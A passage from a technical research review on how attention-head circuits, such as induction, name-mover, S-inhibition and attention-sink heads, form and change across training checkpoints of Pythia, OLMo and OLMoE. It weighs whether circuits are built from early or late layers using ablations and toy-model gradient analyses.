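| Pythia 1B | 5.7 and two others | 4.4, 7.1 | 7.0 | 4 to 7 | 7 |
| OLMo 1B | None | 2.11 or 4.12 | 12.8 and the other of 2.11 and 4.12 | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 6.1, 7.15, 10.2 | Two of 5.10, 7.0, 12.14 | 9.8 and the remaining one | 7 | 8 |

The median layer of OLMoE's induction heads is almost the same in the first and final sets, although most of the heads are different. The final heads are 5.10, 7.0, 9.8 and 12.14, so their median layer is 8. A similarity of 0.29 means that the two sets share two heads out of seven, so the first set had five heads. Head 9.8 was still below the threshold at first, so the two shared heads must be among the other three. Whichever two they are, the first set had a median layer of 7. The median therefore moved by one layer, and a change of test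 can move it by at least that much in a finished model.

The median layer can also fail to reflect a change in depth. In OLMo, the last induction head to join was head 12.8, in layer 12, eight layers after the next deepest. The final median is still 4, but the mean is 6. At the start, the only induction head was in layer 2 or 4.

The late-arriving heads that Xu singles out, 7.0, 12.8 and 9.8, are at relative depths of 0.47, 0.80 and 0.60. In Pythia 160M, the successor function and the name-mover role of head 4.6 also ended up in later layers. These five examples, which the researchers chose for other reasons, are too few to establish a trend towards later layers, but they give some reason to look for one.

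Previous-token heads changed less in the two dense models (those without experts), Pythia 1B and OLMo. Few of them dropped out of the class in these models, while turnover was higher in OLMoE. In Pythia 1B, Xu follows previous-token head 3.5, which comes before all four induction heads named in the table. These heads kept their depth order even though the induction class changed.

The first induction heads may have appeared before the first checkpoint in this comparison. OLMoE's earliest published checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, when five heads already passed the test. For Pythia 1B, Xu used no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. The comparison leaves out any heads that gained and lost the pattern before these points, so the true turnover may be higher.

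Xu had only one training run of each model, so the particular layers could also differ in another run. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different random seeds. Every run learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different heads. If the same is true of the larger models, other runs may have a similar amount of turnover without the same changes in head 5.7 or 9.8.

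### Fading heads that stop mattering and fading heads that don't

A head that loses the induction pattern could still contribute to induction in some other way. To test this, Xu set the output of these heads to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was B. As a control, Xu did the same to random heads in the same layers. In the table, $z$ is the final result minus the average control result, in standard deviations of the controls. A strongly negative value means the heads matter more than others in their layers.

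| Heads removed | Role at the end of training | Change at formation (percentage points) | Change at the end (percentage points) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: three fading heads | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B: final induction heads | Induction | – | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE: fading heads together | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 | Below 0 |
| OLMoE: 10.2 | Attention sink | – | −0.3 | −1.1 |
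| OLMoE: 6.1 | Duplicate-token | – | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE: 3.15 | Duplicate-token throughout | – | −3.2 | −5.6 |

The result depended on what the head did next. Some fading heads, including all three in Pythia 1B and head 10.2 in OLMoE, became attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token of the text regardless of its content. Removing these heads at the end of training had about as much effect as removing random heads, so they had left the circuit.

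Two heads in OLMoE, 6.1 and 7.15, became duplicate-token heads instead. They stopped attending to the token after the first A and began attending to the first A itself. By the end of training, 6.1 had almost completely lost its induction pattern, but accuracy still fell by 3.1 percentage points when Xu removed it.

Xu argues that such heads still matter because finding a token's earlier occurrence is a step in induction. Head 3.15 supports this. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never showed the induction pattern, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.48 points for the controls.

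These losses are large relative to OLMoE's accuracy on this test, which was only 4.8% at the end of training. The separate losses from removing heads 6.1 and 3.15 add up to 6.3 points, which is more than the model's total accuracy. This would make sense if the two heads were part of the same chain, since removing either one would cause much of the same loss.

Such low accuracy also makes the results less certain. Pythia 1B's accuracy must have been at least 10.2% at formation, because removing its fading heads lowered it by 10.2 points, but it was only 4.05% at the end of training. A single set of control heads can shift a score this low by several points, so Xu used four to eight sets for each comparison. The use of random tokens is another limitation. Xu confirmed on natural text that the OLMoE heads found this way perform induction at the end of training, but there is no such check for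 the earlier checkpoints.

A head can become an attention sink and still perform another function. At the end of training, all eight heads in layer 4 of Pythia 1B count as sinks by their strongest attention pattern, including head 4.4, the model's strongest induction head. The heads that stopped mattering had lost the induction pattern as well as gaining the sink pattern.

Heads rarely seem to stop being sinks once they become sinks, and Xu found none that did in any of the three models. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Duplicate-token heads can therefore change roles and stay in the circuit, but a head that becomes only a sink probably leaves it permanently.

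### Duplicate-token heads after induction heads

The change of role in OLMoE also altered the order of duplicate-token and induction heads. In GPT-2 small, every duplicate-token head comes before every induction head. The same was true among the heads discussed here at OLMoE's first checkpoint, because head 3.15 was in an earlier layer than all five induction heads.

By the end of training, 6.1 and 7.15 had joined 3.15 as duplicate-token heads, and the induction heads were 5.10, 7.0, 9.8 and 12.14. Both new duplicate-token heads come after 5.10, and 7.15 shares a layer with 7.0. If each duplicate-token head is paired with each induction head, the duplicate-token head comes first in 9.5 of the 12 pairs (79%), counting the tie as half. The share was 100% earlier in training, and it fell because these two heads took on the role, since no head changed layers.

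The IOI circuit can work with duplicate-token heads and induction heads in either order. The order matters more if OLMoE's duplicate-token heads feed its induction heads, as Xu's account implies. When induction works through the induction head's query, a duplicate-token head could supply the position of the first A.

A duplicate-token head can do this only for induction heads in later layers. Head 6.1 could supply 7.0, 9.8 and 12.14, and head 7.15 could supply 9.8 and 12.14. Neither could supply 5.10, which would have to rely on earlier heads such as 3.15. Xu's ablations measure the effect on accuracy but don't show which heads read the signal, so they can't confirm any of these links. Path patching from 6.1 and 7.15 to the queries of the three later induction heads would directly test the links between them.

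## Why training might build a circuit from early layers up or from late layers down

When a model runs, the heads of a circuit pass signals from early layers to late ones. Training doesn't have to build the heads in that order, and there is a plausible argument for each direction.

The argument for early layers first is that learning to read a signal doesn't help a model until an earlier layer writes that signal. A name mover can't use the S-inhibition signal until some head writes it, and an S-inhibition head can't use the position of the first "John" until a duplicate-token or induction head supplies it.

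Training might build a circuit from late layers down because an earlier part may not help until the later part it acts on exists. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, the model's prediction error. Name movers, in the later layers, copy an earlier name to the output, which lowers the loss at once because names recur in text. S-inhibition heads steer that copying, so the gradient favours them only after the name movers have appeared.

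Both arguments rest on the same piece of mathematics. Suppose an early, a middle and a late component have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the circuit works only through their product. With a loss of $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, training increases $a$ at the rate

$$bc\,(1-abc),$$

which is zero if either of the other two is zero. The same is true of $b$ and $c$, so the formula favours neither end. The direction depends on which components already do something useful before training. An untrained attention head spreads its attention almost evenly, so it moves a little of every earlier token, including the right one. An untrained output matrix writes noise. This difference favours late layers first, at least in small models.

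### A two-layer example

A task from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* shows the effect in numbers. The model sees two pictures, each followed by a label, and then one of the pictures again. For example, after "A 0 B 1 A" it should answer "0". Each sequence assigns the pictures random labels from a set of five. Guessing among all five labels gives a loss of $\ln 5 = 1.61$, and guessing between the two in the sequence gives $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

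The usual solution has three parts. The first layer attends from each label to the picture before it (previous-token attention). The second layer compares the final picture with what the first layer wrote at each label (matching), then writes the label it attends to into the output (copying).

Matching works a little even if the first layer is untrained. With even attention, the first layer writes an average of all tokens so far. If the final picture is A, it makes up 1/2 of the two-token average at label 0 and 1/4 of the four-token average at label 1. If the final picture is B, its shares are 0 and 1/4. The right label leads by 1/4 in both cases, compared with 1 when the first layer attends only to the previous token.

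The table gives the loss for each of these leads, assuming that the model divides its probability between the two labels in proportion to the attention they receive, and that matching multiplies a label's attention by $e^{4s}$, where $s$ is the share.

| Parts in place | Loss | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | – |
| Previous-token attention | 1.61 | 0 |
| Previous-token attention and matching | 1.61 | 0 |
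| Copying | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Copying and previous-token attention | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Copying and matching | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| All three | 0.02 | 1.59 |

The three parts could appear in six orders, but the loss falls at every step only if copying comes first, then matching, then previous-token attention. The real model's loss also stayed at the second level for a while, near 0.69 with accuracy at about 50%, before falling almost to zero.

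The lead from untrained attention shrinks quickly in longer sequences. If the final picture repeats the fifth picture in a long sequence, that fifth picture makes up 1/10 of the average at its own label and 1/12 at the next label.

### The gradient argument in three steps

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, derived the same order from the gradients of a two-layer model. They generated text from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that within each sequence, each of a few trigger characters always had the same output character after it. These outputs changed between sequences. A two-layer model with one head per layer learned an induction circuit and predicted at least 95% of the repeated outputs, while a one-layer model predicted about 55%.

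The analysis fixes most of the weights and trains three matrices, one for each part of the circuit. The derivation uses a sequence of $T$ tokens that ends with the second occurrence of a trigger.

1. *Copying.* With even attention, the second layer's output $x$ is an average over the whole sequence. When the answer is token $k$, that token must be somewhere in the sequence, while the other tokens are no more common than usual. Up to a fixed matrix and a smaller term from the first layer, the difference is

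   $$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{answer } k] - \mathbb{E}[x] \approx \tfrac{1}{T}\,(e_k - \bar e),$$

   where $e_k$ is the embedding of $k$ and $\bar e$ the average embedding. The gradient of the output matrix is proportional to this difference, so the matrix learns to turn "$k$ is present" into a higher score for $k$. Predictions remain close to random, because every other token present also gets a higher score.

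2. *Matching.* Attending more to the answer's first position now raises the right score. The trigger comes just before that position, so it makes up a larger part of the first layer's average there than at a typical position. For an answer near the middle of the sequence, the share is about $2/T$, compared with at most about $1/T$ on average over all positions. The gradient therefore strengthens the match between the trigger at the end and the trigger in the first layer's output.

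3. *Previous-token attention.* The second layer now attends to every position from the first trigger onwards, since all their averages contain the trigger. If the first layer attends from the answer to the token before it, the match becomes stronger at exactly the right place. The gradient favours that change.

Bietti and colleagues trained the three matrices one at a time, from late to early, with a single gradient step each. They proved that this order works, but not that a model would follow it when all three matrices change together.

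Their experiments come closer to testing that. They froze some of the matrices at their random starting values for the first 300 iterations. The two attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix learned the right associations by itself, though accuracy was still poor. Matching was also easier to learn with the first layer's previous-token attention frozen than the other way around. This is strong evidence that copying comes first, but the order of the other two parts, which formed best when trained together, is less clear.

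### When all the parts train together

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, removed the imposed order. Their two-layer model reads $N$ pairs of items and labels, then must give the label of one item. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training can change only 19 independent quantities in the model, however large it is. In experiments, only three of these became large: the strengths of previous-token attention, matching and copying.

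They then let only these three change, starting together from zero. Copying always reaches a strength of 1/2 first, then matching, then previous-token attention. The time this takes grows in proportion to $N$ for copying and to $N^2$ for the other two, so doubling a long list of pairs would roughly double the time for copying and quadruple it for the others. Previous-token attention forms soon after matching because its gradient is strong by then.

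This proof is the best theoretical support for the late-to-early order, but it makes strict assumptions: all items and labels are perfectly distinct to the model, and the question always concerns the last pair. The starting point of zero also matters, because a model that started with some previous-token attention might develop differently.

Gradient descent does not have to build a circuit from late layers down, because an early layer can also have an informative gradient. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) studies sequences in which each token depends on a particular earlier one. In its simplified two-layer model, the gradient of the first attention layer measures the mutual information between pairs of tokens, so that layer learns which earlier token each one depends on.

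Other work gives reasons why the whole circuit might form late, whatever the order of its parts. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained a two-layer model on data that it could partly memorise. It first learned which token usually follows which. This reduced the gradient for the induction circuit to a fraction

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

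of its former size, where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual successor. If these are 10% and 20%, the gradient falls to 28%. The reduction applies to all three parts, so it delays the circuit without changing which part comes first.

The same paper shows that learning order and depth are separate. In a model with three layers and one head in each, an induction circuit can use the first and second layers, the first and third, or the second and third. The starting weights determined which pair formed the circuit. Sometimes one circuit formed because a large starting weight elsewhere held back a competing one. In all three outcomes, previous-token attention comes before the induction head, so the depth order is the same even though the layers differ. Such competition could help explain why changing only the random seed moves a head class to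 earlier or later layers.

### Supplying a part from the start

Freezing shows what happens without a component. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes the opposite experiment, called clamping. From the first step of training, the researchers replaced the activations of one part of the circuit with those it would produce if it worked perfectly, and let the rest of the model learn as usual. If the other parts of the circuit form much faster, then the lack of a working version of the clamped part had been delaying them.

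The researchers clamped activations because clamping weights gave misleading results. A second layer learned quickly above a finished first layer from a run with the same random seed, but more slowly when the first layer came from a run with a different seed. A later head has to learn where in the residual stream an earlier head writes, and that location varies between runs.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
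|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one head | Everything else | Almost the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
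| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth fall, no plateau |

The second row is evidence against the simplest early-to-late argument. Learning became much slower when the researchers forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token. If the later head's development had depended mainly on another head attending to the previous token, this change should have helped a great deal. The researchers suspect that some of the first-layer heads normally help with copying.

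The third row supports a weaker form of the argument, since supplying both the attention and its output made the fall much faster. But this clamp also made the task somewhat easier by keeping the first layer's signal separate from the original tokens. Supplying copying made the fall slightly faster still, which suggests that each end of the circuit delays the other.

The part that delays learning most depends on the data. Adding more kinds of picture slowed only the learning of matching, while adding more labels greatly slowed only the learning of copying. This complicates predictions about language models, which copy from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens instead of five labels. A small model may learn copying first partly because it has so few labels to copy.

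### What differs in ordinary text

The toy tasks leave out another advantage of early heads. Previous-token attention is useless in the two-layer example until another head reads its output, but in ordinary text it can be useful immediately, because the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone. Duplicate-token heads might also be useful before the rest of the IOI circuit exists. Even in the picture task, first-layer heads contributed directly to the output early in training and stopped doing so later.

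A stronger form of the early-to-late argument is that early heads may form first because they help with other predictions, and later heads can then use the signals that already exist. A name mover may also form early for this reason, since copying a recent name is often a good guess. An S-inhibition head is less useful by itself, because its known role is to pass a signal between the two ends of the circuit.

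*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives only a rough check, following a two-layer model with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. Its indicators for induction patterns stay small in both layers until about step 2,000. They then rise slowly, and the rise becomes rapid before step 10,000. Because both layers change over the same period, the indicators don't clearly support building from the early layer up or from the late layer down.

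The IOI circuit is also longer than an induction circuit. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), small models learned a task that needs several retrieval steps. They first formed an induction head, then added other heads one by one. If the IOI circuit grows like this, it might start in the middle, with induction heads, rather than at either end. Toy models of IOI can't resolve this question, because the solution Adhikari found has only one layer and therefore no chain of heads across layers.

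### Predictions for the IOI heads

Each argument implies an order in which the classes of heads form. A third possibility is that heads that are useful by themselves form first, whether they are at the early or late end of the circuit.

| Argument | Predicted formation order | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers up | Previous-token, induction, S-inhibition, name-mover | Name movers form before S-inhibition heads |
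| Late layers down | Name-mover, S-inhibition, induction, previous-token | Previous-token heads form before induction heads can match or copy |
| Useful heads first | S-inhibition last, the others in any order | S-inhibition heads form before any of the other three classes |

Duplicate-token heads should form alongside the induction heads under the late-to-early account, and at any point before the S-inhibition heads under the other two. Copy-suppression heads don't help distinguish the three accounts, because they act on tokens that already have high scores and so could form after the name movers under any of them.

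These predictions need a common definition of formation, such as the first checkpoint at which a class reaches half its final score. If two classes form at the same checkpoint, they are tied, and the tie doesn't refute any of the predictions. The four classes in the table have 24 possible orders. The first two arguments each allow only one order, while the third allows six, so the third would be right by chance a quarter of the time.

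The choice of test matters even more, because path patching can't find S-inhibition heads before a name mover exists. A study that uses it to find them would therefore reject the early-to-late order even if the S-inhibition heads formed first. A fair study would label each class of head without reference to later heads, and would identify name movers by their copy score alone.

If the late-to-early argument is right, a single name mover head should also reach half its final copy score before it reaches half its final preference for attending to "Mary" over "John". If the preference comes first, or the two always rise together, the argument fails for the step it explains best.

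The logit difference can also test whether the circuit forms from late layers to early ones. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so a head that attends equally to each name and copies it raises the score of "John" about twice as much. If name movers form before other heads direct their attention, the logit difference should fall below zero for a time and become positive only when S-inhibition heads form. A negative value would be weak support for the late-to-early order, because other heads could also favour a repeated name. A logit difference that rose from zero without becoming clearly negative would count against that order, provided the checkpoints were close enough together to catch a brief fall.

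## The order in which the components appear in language models

Testing a prediction about the order in which heads form requires a criterion for when a head has formed, and different criteria can give very different points in training for the same head.

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) compared attention patterns with causal effects at intermediate checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu took the heads that belong to a class at the end of training and measured, at earlier checkpoints, how many times more attention they gave to their usual target than to a random position. Xu counted the pattern as present when this ratio reached 30. Xu then set the heads' output to zero and compared the damage with that from disabling random sets of the same size.

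### Attention patterns without effects, and effects without patterns

In OLMo 1B at step 1,000 (2 billion tokens), the heads that later became attention sinks gave no extra attention to the first token of the text (their ratio was 0.6). Disabling them still lowered accuracy to 6.1 standard deviations below the average for random heads. In Pythia 1B at step 512 (1.1 billion tokens), the previous-token heads had a ratio of 74, but disabling them did no harm, and the model's loss was lower than with random heads disabled.

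The OLMo result doesn't show that these heads already worked as attention sinks at step 1,000. Xu chose them for their role at the end of training, and heads can change roles, so they may have mattered at that step for some other reason. The loss also changed by only 0.4 standard deviations.

A simple explanation for the Pythia result is that, in an induction circuit, a previous-token head helps only once an induction head reads its output. In a study of head turnover in the same three models, Xu found that head 4.4, which ends up as the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, had an induction ratio of only 3.9 at step 512. If the Pythia result holds for ordinary text, it is also evidence against the idea that previous-token attention is useful from the start.

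Xu also dated head 4.4 by estimating how many independent directions its output varies in across many texts. This number jumped from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion training tokens. The head first passed the attention test at the 6.3 billion token checkpoint, after about twelve times as many tokens.

The copy score is computed only from a head's weights, so a head can pass the test before it attends to names at all. Name movers therefore seem to form earlier in training than they would on a test of whether they pick out "Mary".

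### Timings in the Pythia suite

Tigges and colleagues used the total score of each class of attention head in each model's circuits to date when that class emerged. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, but at varying speeds and strengths.

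These ranges are too close together to establish an order. Pythia has only four checkpoints between 2 and 8.5 billion tokens, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. The induction heads don't seem to form later than the name movers, but the two classes could have formed together in some models. The timings also don't show whether copy-suppression heads form before or after name movers, and there are none for S-inhibition, previous-token or duplicate-token heads.

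The method may also date name movers too late. It scores only heads that are in the circuit, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does the task poorly, are generally not meaningful. Keeping 80% of the model's performance is an odd target when the logit difference is negative. A head that copied names before the model could do the task might be left out of the circuit. The close match in timing between name movers and performance is therefore partly a product of the method.

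Models from 410M to 2.8B parameters learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the same rate as the 160M model, so learning speed did not rise steadily with size. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a limit on how quickly the relevant attention heads can form may explain this.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

In Pythia 1B, previous-token heads appeared first on the attention test. They had a clear pattern at step 512, when head 4.4 did not. By step 1,000, the highest induction ratio of any head was 125, well above Xu's threshold of 50 for induction heads. The induction pattern therefore seems to have formed between these two checkpoints.

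In a summary table in Xu's study, one of the final induction heads passes the test at 0.5 billion tokens, but elsewhere the study dates the first such heads in this model to about 6 billion. The second date comes from a comparison that skips step 1,000, which is why it is later than the gap given here would suggest.

This order agrees with depth order and counts against the circuit forming from the late layers down, at least for the attention patterns. It doesn't show when the induction heads learned to copy, because a head could have suitable copying weights before it attended to the right place. Trott's dates for small Pythia models don't show which of the two classes came first, because previous-token attention in those models began to rise between 1 and 4 billion tokens, and the usual date for induction heads falls within that range.

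Comparing the number of heads in each class gives a different result.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads (ratio 50) | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 30 previous-token heads (ratio 30) | 6 billion tokens | 117 billion | 20 billion |

In OLMo, induction heads appear to come long before previous-token heads, but this may be because the milestone for previous-token heads requires ten times as many. An induction circuit may need only one or two previous-token heads, so OLMo could have had enough of them long before it had 30. In Pythia and OLMoE the two kinds of head tie, which is also weak evidence about the order because Xu's checkpoints for these models have gaps early in training.

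### A period in which models prefer the wrong name

If the late-to-early argument is right, the logit difference should fall below zero for a while during training. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports such a dip in 15 training runs. The runs cover two model families, three sizes and nine variants with a different random seed, data order or starting weights.

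Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the dip in more detail in *Copying Before Suppression*. They measured accuracy as the share of sentences in which "Mary" scores higher than "John", so guessing gives 50%. Pythia 160M's accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens) and then recovered. All eight Pythia sizes tended to score "John" higher for a period during training.

The model was hardly doing the task at this point. In Pythia 160M, "John" had an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%. The top prediction was neither name on 98.7% of the sentences. General language ability was improving at the same time, as the loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

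To find the source of the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M with the residual stream from a sentence that has a third name in that place.

| Checkpoint | Normal logit difference | After the replacement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.75 | +0.20 | +0.95 |
| End of training | +3.79 | −0.33 | −4.12 |

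Replacing the second "John" helps early in training and does harm later. The results after the replacement are close to zero in both cases, because without the second "John" the model has little basis for preferring either name. The replacement therefore removes a preference for "John" at step 2,000 and a preference for "Mary" at the end. At step 2,000, the second "John" mostly makes the model more likely to predict "John", while by the end, later heads use it to identify which name to avoid.

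Replacing the residual stream with a random vector of the same length had almost the same effect (+0.92 and −4.13). The effect therefore comes from removing the information about the second "John", and the third name contributes little. *Detection Without Suppression* reports nearly identical figures, and a change of exactly 0.000 for the same replacement at another position. That control is weaker than it looks, because the two sentences are identical before the second "John", and the change has to be zero if the position comes from that part.

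### What the model can detect during the dip

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. During the dip in Pythia 160M, a probe on the residual stream at the second "John" classified the name as repeated or not with 99% accuracy. *Detection Without Suppression* contrasts this with the model's 41% accuracy on the task, which is higher than Dahiya and Blondin's figure but still below chance.

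A probe already reached about 89% at random initialisation, so most of the signal it detects doesn't depend on trained heads. The probe therefore can't show when duplicate-token heads form.

Dahiya and Blondin also checked whether the information a probe finds is what pushes the model towards "John". When they removed the direction that marks repetition from the residual stream at step 2,000, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%. It fell to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much, so if anything the signal was already helping a little.

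In Pythia, the first MLP receives only the embedding of the current token, so it can't detect that a name appeared earlier, though Dahiya and Blondin describe its output as sensitive to repetition. In five Pythia sizes from 70M to 1.4B, they improved the logit difference at the low point by replacing this output with the MLP's output from a sentence without a repeated name. The replacement just makes the second "John" look more like a different name, so the improvement isn't evidence that the models detect the repetition this early.

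### Heads that copy "John"

To find the heads behind the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn at the low point. They kept the heads whose replacement made "Mary" more probable and also improved its score relative to "John" and an unrelated third name. This gave 21 heads in Pythia 160M, 17 in 410M and 22 in 1B. They then tested these fixed lists on new names and sentences by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over sentences without a repeated name. The logit difference improved in all three models.

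That test shows that the heads favour "John", but not that they copy names. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the first "John" with those of another name. In Pythia 160M, the score for "John" fell by 2.03 and the score for the other name rose by 2.26, so the heads were copying whichever name they read.

In all three models, two mentions of "John" raised its score by less than the sum of the effects of each mention alone. A special boost for repeated names should have raised it by more than that sum, so the copying doesn't seem to involve one.

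The 21 heads listed for Pythia 160M include five of the 14 heads in the finished circuit that Tigges and colleagues mapped, where chance would give about two. The five are two of the circuit's four name movers (8.2 and 10.7), two of its three induction heads (4.6 and 4.11) and S-inhibition head 6.6. Head 4.6 is also one of the five heads that most strongly favour "John" at step 2,000, about when it began to act as a name mover.

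Two of the later name movers were therefore already copying names, or at least helping heads that did, when the model still ranked the wrong name higher. The presence of head 6.6 is more surprising, since an S-inhibition head should work against "John". It may have had another role then, or it may have directed later heads towards "John" before it learned to direct them away.

### The head that later suppresses "John"

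Dahiya and Blondin then found the head that does most to favour "Mary" at the end of training and followed it back to the low point.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of the low point | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Change from replacing the copying heads | +0.80 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Main suppressing head | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
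| Its attention to the second "John" at the low point | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The same at the end of training | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Logit difference at the low point with the head's final weights | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |

At the low point, the suppressing head was almost inactive in all three models. Multiplying its output by 16 in Pythia 160M still left the logit difference at −0.54, so it was not just a weak version of the final head.

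For the last row, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the model at its low point and left everything else unchanged. This made the logit difference positive and closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the finished model. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%.

The transplant is better evidence than the probe that detection comes before suppression. The suppressing head has to find the repeated name, and it could do this with only the signals available at the low point. The model therefore had those signals, whatever they are, before it had a head that used them properly.

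Head 8.9 also shows that the estimate of when a head forms depends on the test. Its attention to the second "John" rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.85 at step 3,000, close to its final value. Its direct effect on the score of "John" was 22% of its final strength at step 3,000 and 74% at step 5,000. If a head counts as formed once it reaches half its final score, 8.9 formed by step 3,000 as measured by attention, but between steps 3,000 and 5,000 as measured by direct effect.

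To compare copying heads and suppressing heads directly, Dahiya and Blondin trained another 160M model, saved checkpoints more often, and tested a group of each with the same intervention. The copying heads already had a reliable effect at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint in this test, while the suppressing heads first had one at step 6,000.

This comparison is biased towards the order it finds, because Dahiya and Blondin chose the copying heads at the low point and the suppressing heads at the end of training. Each group should therefore look strongest around the time at which it was chosen. Other heads could have done the suppressing earlier and then stopped. If so, they were too weak to stop the model from preferring "John", so the dip is the best evidence against this objection.

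### Whether copying precedes S-inhibition

The claim that copying comes before suppression is well supported in these three models, but the suppression could be either S-inhibition, which works through the name movers, or copy suppression, which doesn't. Dahiya and Blondin used the neutral term "suppressing head" and did not test whether these heads work through name movers.

Head 8.9 in Pythia 160M is one of the copy-suppression heads in Tigges and colleagues' diagram, and its strong direct effect on "John" fits that label. Head 12.12 in Pythia 410M could be an S-inhibition head, because its direct effect is about a third as large as head 8.9's and it is close to the layers where S-inhibition heads appear in GPT-2 medium, which also has 24 layers. This is only a guess without path patching to the name movers.

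*Detection Without Suppression* found that disabling the S-inhibition heads had no large effect during the dip. By the end of training, they contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers did. Together with the evidence for early copying, these results suggest that name copying appears before S-inhibition during training, the reverse of their depth order.

An S-inhibition head can affect the output only if a later head responds to it, so a small effect could mean that the signal was there but the name movers did not yet use it. The order in which these heads appear is therefore still an inference. A direct test would check, at each checkpoint, whether the S-inhibition heads already write the position of the first "John", and would also have to follow the same name movers through training to measure when they begin to attend more to "Mary" than to "John".

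The layers of the copying heads don't show a clean reversal either. The copying heads have a median layer of 7 in Pythia 160M, where the suppressing head is in layer 8, and 7.5 in Pythia 1B, where it is in layer 11. In both models, then, the copying heads, which became important first, are mostly in earlier layers than the suppressing head. In Pythia 410M, however, their median layer is 14 and the suppressing head is in layer 12. In all three models, the copying heads span at least ten layers, from before the suppressing head to well after it.

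### Other models and other training data

In two GPT-2 models trained independently at Stanford, the logit difference was −1.48 and −1.74 at step 1,500. Replacing the head that later became the suppressing head changed it by about −0.002 at that step. By the end of training, replacing the same head lowered it by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. Suppression therefore also appeared late outside Pythia, but Dahiya and Blondin did not run their copying test on these two models.

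They leave open whether copying comes first because suppression is useless without it, as the late-to-early argument holds, or because of the training data.

Their own training experiments show that the training data affect how accuracy develops. They trained small models on Wikipedia text and replaced some of it with sentences like those in the IOI task. When they replaced 5% or 15% of the text, accuracy on new names dipped below chance and then recovered. When they replaced 30%, accuracy was already above chance at the first evaluation after training began. Copying might still have come first in that case, but too briefly to appear in the checkpoints.

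Suppression doesn't always follow within the available training time. Two small models trained on ordinary web text developed a preference for the repeated name but never a strong one for the correct name, and ended with logit differences of +0.14 and −0.23.

### Attention sinks spread from the middle layers

The comparisons so far involve different classes of heads. Attention sinks are a single class that ends up in most layers of a model, which makes it possible to see where the class first appears. If training built this class from the early layers up, sinks should appear first in the lowest layers that ever have them.

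Xu found a different pattern. The first sinks in Pythia 1B appeared by 6.3 billion tokens in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14. By 21 billion tokens they had spread to layers 4, 5, 9 and 15, while layers 0 to 3 never had any. OLMoE had sinks in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13 at its first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, but none in layer 2 until 2.5 trillion. Layers 0 and 1 had no sinks at any checkpoint in any of the three models.

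OLMo 1B fits this pattern less well. Xu dates its first sink, in layer 4, to 10 billion tokens, but the accompanying sink counts are zero until 117 billion. At that point the model had 19 sinks, all in layers 3 to 5 of its 16 layers, closer to the bottom than the middle. By 264 billion tokens, sinks were spread through most of the model from layer 2 up.

These dates describe when the attention pattern appears, and a head can be important before it becomes a sink, as with the OLMo heads that mattered at step 1,000. Sinks are not part of the IOI circuit, but they show that heads of one kind can form in an order that goes neither from shallow to deep layers nor from deep to shallow.

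### Depth order and formation order, pair by pair

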